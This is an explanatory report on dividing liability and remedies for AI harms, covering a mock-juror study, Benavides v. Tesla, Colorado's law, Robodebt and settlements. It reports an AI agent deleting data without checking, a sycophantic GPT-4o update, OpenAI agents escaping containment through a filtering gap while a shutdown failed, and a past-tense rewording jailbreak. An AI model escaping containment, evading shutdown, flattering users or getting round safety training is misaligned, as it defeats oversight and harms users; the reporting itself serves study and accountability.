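| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $99,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Comparative negligence, missing share divided by fault | $99,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $99,000 | $99,000 | $99,000 |

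Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with most of the fault, so one percentage point can double what a defendant pays. Suppose damages are $100,000, the victim is blameless and the user has no money. A deployer with 50 per cent of the fault pays $50,000, but one with 51 per cent pays $100,000. One point can also decide whether a victim recovers anything. In states that bar recovery at 50 per cent, a victim with 49 per cent of the fault recovers $51,000 and one with 50 per cent recovers nothing.

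### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

An AI system is not a legal person, so a jury can't assign it a percentage of the fault. Jurors may still blame it, and someone else then has to take on its share. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 199 American adults recruited online.

Participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault, made up of carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability. Each then judged two of four invented cases, which produced 398 records. In every case a victim lost $100,000 and sued both the AI's user and the company that had built and deployed it:

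- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan cloned an influencer's voice and posted the recordings online, and a scammer used one to convince her husband that someone had kidnapped her.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition ignored the AI's advice to see a doctor, followed its diet, and added a weekly fast that his friend, the AI's user, had suggested.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which learned passages from it and repeated them to strangers.
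- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asked an AI to speed up his website, and it deleted the records of another business on the same server.

In the first phase of the experiment, participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Then they learned that the AI could not bear fault, and divided the fault among the other three. In the last phase, they learned some apportionment rules and divided the fault again, while a calculator showed how much each defendant might have to pay.

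Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both their cases, 36 per cent blamed the AI itself at least once. Participants blamed it in nearly 40 per cent of records for the manuscript and data cases, where the company's product had contributed to the harm, but in only 16 per cent for the kidnapping case and 10 per cent for the diet case. One participant gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Participants who saw everyday AI systems as having minds were, at most, slightly more likely to blame the AI.

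Nguyen and colleagues measured in two ways where the AI's share of the blame went when the AI was no longer an option. Three participants in the manuscript case had started with the same division: 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the deployer, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI.

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take on everything its AI did, which would give shares of 10, 55 and 35. Any sizeable shortfall in the deployer's share counts as "leakage" to the victim or the user. The stricter proportional measure scales up the three remaining shares to total 100, which gives about 12, 47 and 41, and counts as leakage only what the victim or user receives beyond that.

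| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | No | No |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | Yes | No |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | Yes | Yes |

Participant P033 cut the deployer's share of fault by ten points when the deployer's product could no longer be blamed. If the user had no money and several liability applied, the victim would collect $30,000 under P033's division, compared with $47,000 under P099's and $55,000 under P167's.

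By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI, or 73 per cent. It went to the user alone in 31 of them, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure it leaked in 26 of 95 records, or 27 per cent. (The other two had put all the fault on the AI, which left nothing to scale up.)

The 73 per cent figure assumes that the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share. A Pennsylvania case offers a good legal analogy. A jury gave an employee 19 per cent of the fault and the employer 45, and the court added the two together, which took the employer past the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint and several liability. But a participant who scaled up the other shares in proportion had not singled anyone out for more blame, and American courts usually reallocate the share of a party who can't pay in the same way. The 27 per cent figure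 is therefore better evidence that blame moved towards users and victims. Even that may be too high, because some participants may just have changed their minds, and the experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

### Do jurors aim for the threshold?

Nguyen and colleagues tested four rules that leave victims with nothing if their share of fault reaches a threshold. They found little sign that people adjust their judgements to keep the victim below it, as a sympathetic juror might by choosing 49 per cent when the threshold is 50. In the last phase, 10 of the 258 records from people who had learned about a threshold moved across it, compared with 3 of the 131 from people who had not. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself, but together they raised the share of outcomes that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage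 points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 7.6.

Some of the few people who crossed a threshold chose a figure just past it. One cut the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent and called it "a small adjustment". Another raised the deployer's from 10 to 51 per cent, assuming that the company had led the user to think the manuscript was safe, though the case description did not suggest this. None of those who gave an explanation acknowledged the threshold or its effect on what the victim would receive.

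Real verdicts, with real money at stake, suggest a larger effect. In 2012 Eli Best and John Donohue found that juries were less likely to assign more than half the fault to the victim in states with a 51 per cent bar than in states without a bar, though those states may differ in other ways.

Nguyen and colleagues propose holding companies and users jointly and severally liable when they deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause a single, unintended harm. If blame shifts from the AI to a user who can't pay, the victim could still collect damages from the deployer. They note that Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability but keep joint and several liability for toxic spills, and that the EU's new Directive makes businesses jointly and severally liable when more than one is liable for the same damage. They accept that the change could burden small AI companies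 and slow them down.

The proposal deals with the right problem, but the experiment gives it only modest support. The proposal would change nothing in the 23 records where blame shifted only to the victim, since that blame reduces the award before anyone collects it. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that jurors are unlikely to invent fault for an innocent company to make sure the victim gets paid, but they did not tell participants whether any party could pay. Jurors who don't know that the user can't pay have little reason to invent fault, whereas jurors in a real trial may well guess that a restaurant owner has less money than an AI company.

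The participants all had university degrees, read only one paragraph about each case, and neither heard from lawyers nor discussed the case with other jurors. The proposal would also harm some of the people it is meant to help. If a start-up that is 90 per cent at fault goes bankrupt, the victim could collect the full damages from a user who is 10 per cent at fault and has some savings. A legislature could avoid that by applying the rule only to businesses.

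### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known verdict on an AI-assisted product divided the fault between a driver and a carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

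In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver, McGee, and 33 per cent on Tesla. The plaintiffs had argued that the car should have limited where drivers could use Autopilot, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla's appeal, notes that the case went to trial only on strict liability. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to prove that Tesla was careless, and the jurors had to compare McGee's carelessness with the car's defects. The two have no common scale, and another jury could reasonably have chosen quite different percentages.

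The victims' losses came to about $129 million, of which Tesla had to pay $43 million, Michigan Public (2025) reported. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's portion included $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee's 67 per cent share would be about $86 million, but he had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, so the verdict cost him nothing more. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so the victims could not collect his share from Tesla. They could have done so under the EU's new Directive, because a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim.

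The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla was therefore held liable for $243 million, nearly twice the victims' entire loss, although it bore only a third of the fault. It had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, Fortune (2025) reported. The company says a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek (2026). That cap would reduce the total to about $170 million.

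Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla, as did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who want the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the three-to-one cap (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). No ruling had been reported by early December.

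The argument over the driver's share of fault is most likely to matter for other AI products. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups say that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They warn that manufacturers will leave out helpful technology if adding some makes them liable for not adding more. The Washington Legal Foundation adds that a company should not face punitive damages when someone else was mainly at fault.

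McGee's carelessness is a good reason to give him the larger share of the blame, as the jury did. It is a weaker reason to spare Tesla punishment, because a company can behave very badly even when someone else behaved worse. The foundation makes a stronger argument when it says that proof of a defect is not proof of serious misconduct. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of such misconduct, and the appeal court will have to decide whether the plaintiffs provided it.

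The case also shows how much the division of fault depends on who holds the evidence. Electrek reports that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Without that data, the jurors might have had little evidence besides McGee's admissions.

Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, but in most fatal Autopilot crashes the person killed was the driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). If McGee had been the victim, the same percentages of fault would have left him with no compensation from Tesla in most states.

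### Colorado's rule, and the contracts behind it

Tesla built the car and its software, and the company in the mock-juror cases had both built and deployed the AI. When the developer and deployer are separate businesses, they usually settle between themselves who pays. Colorado set a rule for one kind of case in a law that Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although as of May 2026 a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

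Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers lawsuits under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws over important decisions, such as those about loans, that an automated system materially influenced. Courts must divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law creates no new right to sue and no new joint and several liability. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to in a contract.

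Suppose the bank whose scoring model confuses people who share a name operates in Colorado, and the model makes this mistake mostly with applicants from one ethnic group. A court finds unlawful discrimination, awards $100,000, and assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the developer for the matching routine and 40 per cent to the bank for ignoring complaints. The developer owes $60,000 and the bank owes $40,000. But if the developer had sold the model only for choosing who sees advertisements, and the bank had used it to refuse loans, the developer would owe nothing under this rule.

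Many software contracts contain an indemnity, a promise by one business to cover another's liability. Without a further provision, the developer could use one to recover its $60,000 from the bank. The victim would still receive the money, but the bank would pay the full $100,000 for 40 per cent of the fault. If a $20,000 repair to the routine would prevent the award, a developer that expects to pay $60,000 has a reason to make it, but loses that reason if it expects the bank to pay.

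Colorado voids such clauses where they would protect a business from liability for its own part in the discrimination. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) told clients to review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately. A developer can keep its indemnity for uses it didn't intend if it has given deployers the information the law requires. Both sides can still buy insurance, which may move part of the cost to an insurer, and the developer can raise its prices.

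This rule is sensible but narrow. It covers discrimination, not injuries such as the pharmacy customer's bleed, so the assistant's supplier could still make the chain promise to pay for the assistant's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues think companies are well placed to negotiate these terms themselves. That is true of two large corporations, but a small pharmacy that rents a model from one of the biggest AI developers will probably have to accept the standard terms. An indemnity also depends on the business that gives it being able to pay, so if the pharmacy goes bankrupt, the developer has to bear its own share.

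### Fault, control or ability to pay

Dividing a loss by fault is the most natural approach, since people who behaved worse pay more. People can say who was more at fault, but the exact percentages they assign are rough. In the mock-juror study, when one of two parties had a stronger combination of duty and ability to prevent the harm, participants gave it at least as much fault in 84 per cent of pairs, against 58 per cent by chance. But when two parties had the same duty, ability and causal role, participants put their shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37 per cent of the time. This imprecision is a reason to avoid rules under which one percentage point of fault can be worth $50,000.

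The argument for dividing fault by control is that whoever could most easily have prevented the harm should pay for it, because that party will then try harder to prevent the next one. McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up, but he controlled only one car for a few seconds, while Tesla controlled where Autopilot would work in every car it sold. Colorado's test of intended use follows similar reasoning, since a developer can test a system for the uses it is sold for, and the deployer decides whether to go beyond them. However, a court could mistake a job title for control and put the loss on a supervisor in the moral crumple zone who had no real chance to step in.

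Dividing damages by ability to pay gets victims their money and puts the cost on the companies that can most easily insure themselves and spread it over their customers. But each company's share would have little to do with what it did. Victims would be encouraged to sue the richest company with any connection to the accident, and a deployer that was 1 per cent at fault would pay almost as much as one that was 90 per cent at fault. Deployers would then gain little by being more careful, and some would stop serving customers who have no money or insurance of their own.

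Wealth is a better guide when one party can't pay, because someone else has to bear that loss, and a careless company has a weaker claim to be spared than a blameless victim. A court could set the shares by fault, with each party's control as the main evidence of fault, and divide any uncollectible share among the others in proportion to their own shares. In the opening example, the deployer would pay $50,000, which is harsh for 1 per cent of the fault but leaves the victim much better off than $1,000 would.

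Legislators who find that too harsh could limit the extra payment, as American securities law does in some cases when it caps the payment at half the defendant's own share. A deployer that owed $30,000 would then pay at most $45,000, and no single percentage point of fault would double its bill. But a deployer that owed $1,000 would pay at most $1,500, and the victim would bear nearly the whole loss. Compulsory insurance for people who run AI agents would help more in that case, because the user with 98 per cent of the fault could then pay.

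## Whether remedies correct the error

A court can divide damages fairly and still leave the faulty system running. Suppose a bank's scoring model confuses people who have the same name, and the bank pays $20,000 to one applicant it refused because of this error. The other applicants it refused for the same reason remain refused, and the model may confuse someone else tomorrow.

A remedy can compensate the victim, reverse the wrong decision for everyone it affected, or stop the system from repeating it. The bank's payment only compensates the victim. Reopening every refusal in which the name matched but the date of birth didn't would reverse the wrong decisions, but it wouldn't make up for a house that an applicant lost in the meantime. Fixing the matching routine would protect new applicants but do nothing for those the bank had already refused.

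AI rules focus much more on preventing harm than on remedying it, according to *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (2025). *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) examined responses to 1,060 AI incidents and sorted them by whether they aimed to acknowledge harm, attribute responsibility, provide remedies or change the system behind the harm. Most were early, symbolic steps, and few led to accountability or structural reform. Public incident records probably miss some private payments and unpublicized repairs, so remedies may be somewhat more common than the study found.

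### The tools and what they need

| Tool | What it can correct | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | One decision | A person with the facts, the time and the power to overturn it |
| Refund or damages | A loss that money can make up for | A way to find the victims, and a party that can pay |
| Injunction | Future conduct | An order precise enough for someone to check |
| Recall or rollback | A faulty version | A safer version, and control over the copies in use |
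| Retraining | A model's behaviour | Examples of the fault, and new tests afterwards |
| Deletion of a model | Use of a model built on unlawful data | A list of every copy and every model derived from it |
| Ban on use | All harm from that use | Another way to do the work, or a decision to do without it |

An appeal achieves little if the reviewer sees only the original score. EU data protection law lets people ask for a human to reconsider some fully automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

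A successful appeal normally helps only the person who brings it. If one error leads a bank to wrongly refuse 1,000 applicants, and 2 per cent of them appeal and win, the bank will correct 20 refusals and leave 980 in place. It could use those 20 cases to find the rest, but an ordinary right of appeal doesn't oblige it to look.

Restoring an earlier version of a model can correct an error quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing it within days, which it could do because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the previous version. Developers of open-weight models can't withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

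Deletion mainly stops a company from profiting from data it should not have used. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. A ban can go further, and Georgetown Law has collected American orders that ban technologies, practices and even particular executives. Rite Aid's settlement combined deletion with a five-year ban, but neither remedy could undo the harm to a customer who had been searched in front of other shoppers.

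### Why a repaired model needs new tests

Suppose the pharmacy's supplier trains its assistant on questions about "my blood thinner" until it answers them correctly. The assistant may still fail when a customer writes "the tablets for my clot". It may also get worse at something else, because retraining changes numerical weights that the model uses for all its answers.

A retest that uses only the old failures can show complete success even if the repair causes more dangerous answers than it removes. Suppose a fault caused 20 dangerous answers a year, and the repair removed all of them but added one dangerous answer in every 50,000 questions. At two million questions a year, that would be 40 new dangerous answers.

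How well a correction appears to work depends on the test. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues studied methods that correct a single fact by changing some of a model's weights. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 97 per cent, but their tests fed the model the correct answer piece by piece as it responded. Yang and colleagues had the edited models answer ordinary questions unaided, and the success rate was 38.5 per cent. The methods also failed badly after 1,000 edits in a row. Companies can repair a model in other ways, such as retraining it on many examples or adding a filter, so these figures don't predict how often commercial repairs fail.

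Rewording can defeat safety training too. In a paper presented in 2025, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion found that GPT-4o complied with 1 per cent of harmful requests put directly. When they asked how people had done the same things in the past, trying up to 20 wordings of each request, it complied with 88 per cent. Training on past-tense examples could prevent this in another model, but they warned it could also make a model refuse harmless questions.

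Developers' own fixes can also be incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed in a model built for long tasks. The company suspended internal access and added safeguards, but when it replayed the earlier failures, some still got past them.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent out a software update meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot. Four months later, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes in cars that had received it. Owners had to opt in to part of the update, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

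The pharmacy should therefore rerun its whole test, because it no longer uses the model that answered the 30,000 questions without error. The test should also include everyday wordings that the repair team has never seen. Otherwise the assistant may pass only because the team trained it on the test questions.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, not machine learning. From 2015 the government compared welfare recipients' reported incomes with tax office records, and demanded repayment from people it believed it had overpaid. The fault was in a method called income averaging.

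Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives benefits for the other 13. The method spreads her A$26,000 income for the year evenly over 26 fortnights. This treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she was unemployed, so she appears to owe money. She would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years before.

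In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised officials that using averages in this way would be unlawful unless parliament changed the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in five cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings in a higher forum, where a loss could have affected the whole scheme, and it kept using the method on everyone else. The tribunal did not publish the decisions, and the government did not renew Carney's appointment. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded in draft advice that the method was unlawful, but the department never had the advice finalised.

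Appeals therefore helped individuals without correcting the error. Lawsuits at first had the same result. When Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government cancelled it before the judge could rule on the method. Later that year, the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared her debt invalid.

By then the scheme had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (InQueensland, 2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, perhaps because it includes people who received a demand but never paid. The government had expected Robodebt to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million.

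In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to an overview by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised in June, and the government settled a class action that November. Most of the settlement's reported A$1.2 billion was refunds and cancelled debts. Only A$112 million was compensation, or less than A$300 for each person who had paid.

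It took a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, to establish who had known what. Catherine Holmes led the commission, which reported in July 2023. She found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023).

The report also found that Morrison, who had proposed the scheme as social services minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, and that another minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism. It found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible, had done nothing of substance when she learned of the legal problem.

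Holmes used a sealed section to refer some people for possible criminal or civil action. The World Socialist Web Site (2023), a left-wing outlet hostile to both main parties, reported that Morrison, Tudge and two other former ministers denied wrongdoing and said they were not among those referred. In 2024 Australia's Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times in total. Some of those still employed were fined or demoted, but the commissioner could not penalise those who had left. The national anti-corruption commission refused in June 2024 to investigate six people Holmes had referred, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

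A machine-learning system could be harder to correct. Anyone could read Robodebt's formula, and once the government admitted the error, it could search for the debts calculated by averaging. The bank might have to run every application again on a corrected model to find everyone it had wrongly refused, and it could do that only if it had kept the original data.

Robodebt's other problems also apply to AI. Automation let the government apply one mistake to hundreds of thousands of people, and each of them had to find the evidence against it. Officials could settle the cases they were likely to lose and continue with the rest. A company with a faulty AI model could also settle selectively, unless a successful appeal required it to check similar cases.

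### OpenAI's pauses

A developer can repair a fault without waiting for a court, but it then usually judges for itself whether the repair worked. OpenAI twice paused training to make such repairs in the months after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success at tasks) for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen the isolation of its research systems and extend its monitoring, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. Staff who received a top-priority alert would be expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

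A month later those controls partly failed. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the internet address filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

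IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect such an attempt, but the safety case also needed evidence that an alert would stop the model. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and decided to retrain the model involved from scratch. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any such training run continues, though it described full safety cases as an aspiration.

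The changes in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, closely match September's faults. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that models now train without live internet access. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the system automatically alerts staff and pauses the work. A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and output also stops if that control becomes unavailable. OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its own models try to break out.

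These repairs are sensible, but the public evidence that they work comes from OpenAI, whose reviewers are mostly internal. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The committee can question executives, and in 2024 OpenAI gave it the power to delay releases, but it is still part of the organisation whose conduct it judges.

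OpenAI has also set itself deadlines for disclosing incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that simple cases should become public within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases can take longer. Any employee can flag a case, and one who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The deadlines would be an improvement, since the oldest of the six incidents happened the previous October, 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. But the commitment is voluntary, and legal or security obligations can delay publication.

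Outside assessment has only just begun. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December to study how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no fee, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will send its complete findings to the board committee.

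Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may learn least about the kind of model that escaped in September, the most recent escape. Other assessors are examining safeguards and monitoring, but they also face tight limits, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. The company told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

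OpenAI answers to some outside bodies. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how it assesses risks under California's and the EU's rules, and TechSpot mentions a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. A court may be the strongest of these bodies. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, and that the state asked for an order requiring safeguards. If the state wins, a judge could punish OpenAI for dropping a safeguard it can now abandon at will.

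### Settlements that leave the cause unknown

Most lawsuits end before a judge can order a remedy. The first lawsuit against an AI chatbot company was brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Technology Remedies*, note that the case survived an early attempt to dismiss it, but that Character.AI and Google settled before trial. No jury decided whether the chatbot's design had contributed to the death. The lawsuit may still have helped to change the product, because Character.AI announced before the settlement that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats.

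Both sides can have good reasons to settle. Suppose a family has a 40 per cent chance of winning $5 million, and a trial would cost each side $500,000. The family expects to gain $1.5 million from a trial, and the company expects to lose $2.5 million, so any payment between those figures leaves both better off. Suppose the trial would also reveal documents that would cost the company $10 million in lost sales. The company would then pay up to $12.5 million to settle, including $10 million to keep the documents secret. The family may be right to accept, but other customers could go on using a product whose faults they might have learned about at trial.

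Disclosure can greatly increase victims' compensation, as Robodebt shows. The government settled with the victims in 2020 without admitting liability. The royal commission later made public what officials had known, and the victims' lawyers used that evidence to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the original compensation.

Courts could approve confidential payments while refusing to keep dangers secret. Since 1990, Florida law has forbidden court orders whose purpose or effect is to conceal a public hazard. Under a similar rule for AI cases, a court could keep a child's conversations private and still release the company's test results.

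### Orders that change the product

Chapman and colleagues reviewed nearly 100 past remedies, including privacy orders, civil rights settlements and tobacco cases, to advise people suing social media and chatbot companies. They conclude that damages alone rarely change a company's conduct. In 2026, for example, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children, less than the company's average daily revenue. The argument for strict liability can still hold, because one award covers only part of the harm a product may do.

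One proposal is to combine three kinds of order. The first would change the product, for example by forbidding designs that manipulate lonely users into longer conversations. The second would give users ways to report harm, with deadlines for a response. The third would change how the company is run, by requiring a senior compliance officer, an independent monitor and public access to documents from the case.

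Chapman and colleagues trust safer default settings more than optional controls, because most people never change a default. They leave out two common remedies, repeated consent requests, which users stop reading, and staff training, which FTC orders regularly include but which has not been shown to improve product design. A court should therefore require the pharmacy to have the assistant refer unfamiliar medicine names to a pharmacist, and not just order another warning or a training day.

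Four of the paper's eight authors work for Tech Justice Law, which is suing OpenAI, so they have an interest in stronger orders. Many of the paper's examples also show only what companies agreed to do. Settlements with General Motors and Honda required changes to products, but they don't show that injuries fell. The paper partly meets this objection by recommending that companies measure the results. One method is to keep some users on the old version so that a monitor can compare them with everyone else, though companies shouldn't do this with a version known to be dangerous.

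The monitor's independence matters as much as the wording of the order. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC privacy order that required regular outside assessments. An accounting firm paid by Facebook found the company's privacy controls effective during a period when Facebook knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of users. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the order. This case is a good reason for courts to choose and appoint monitors themselves.
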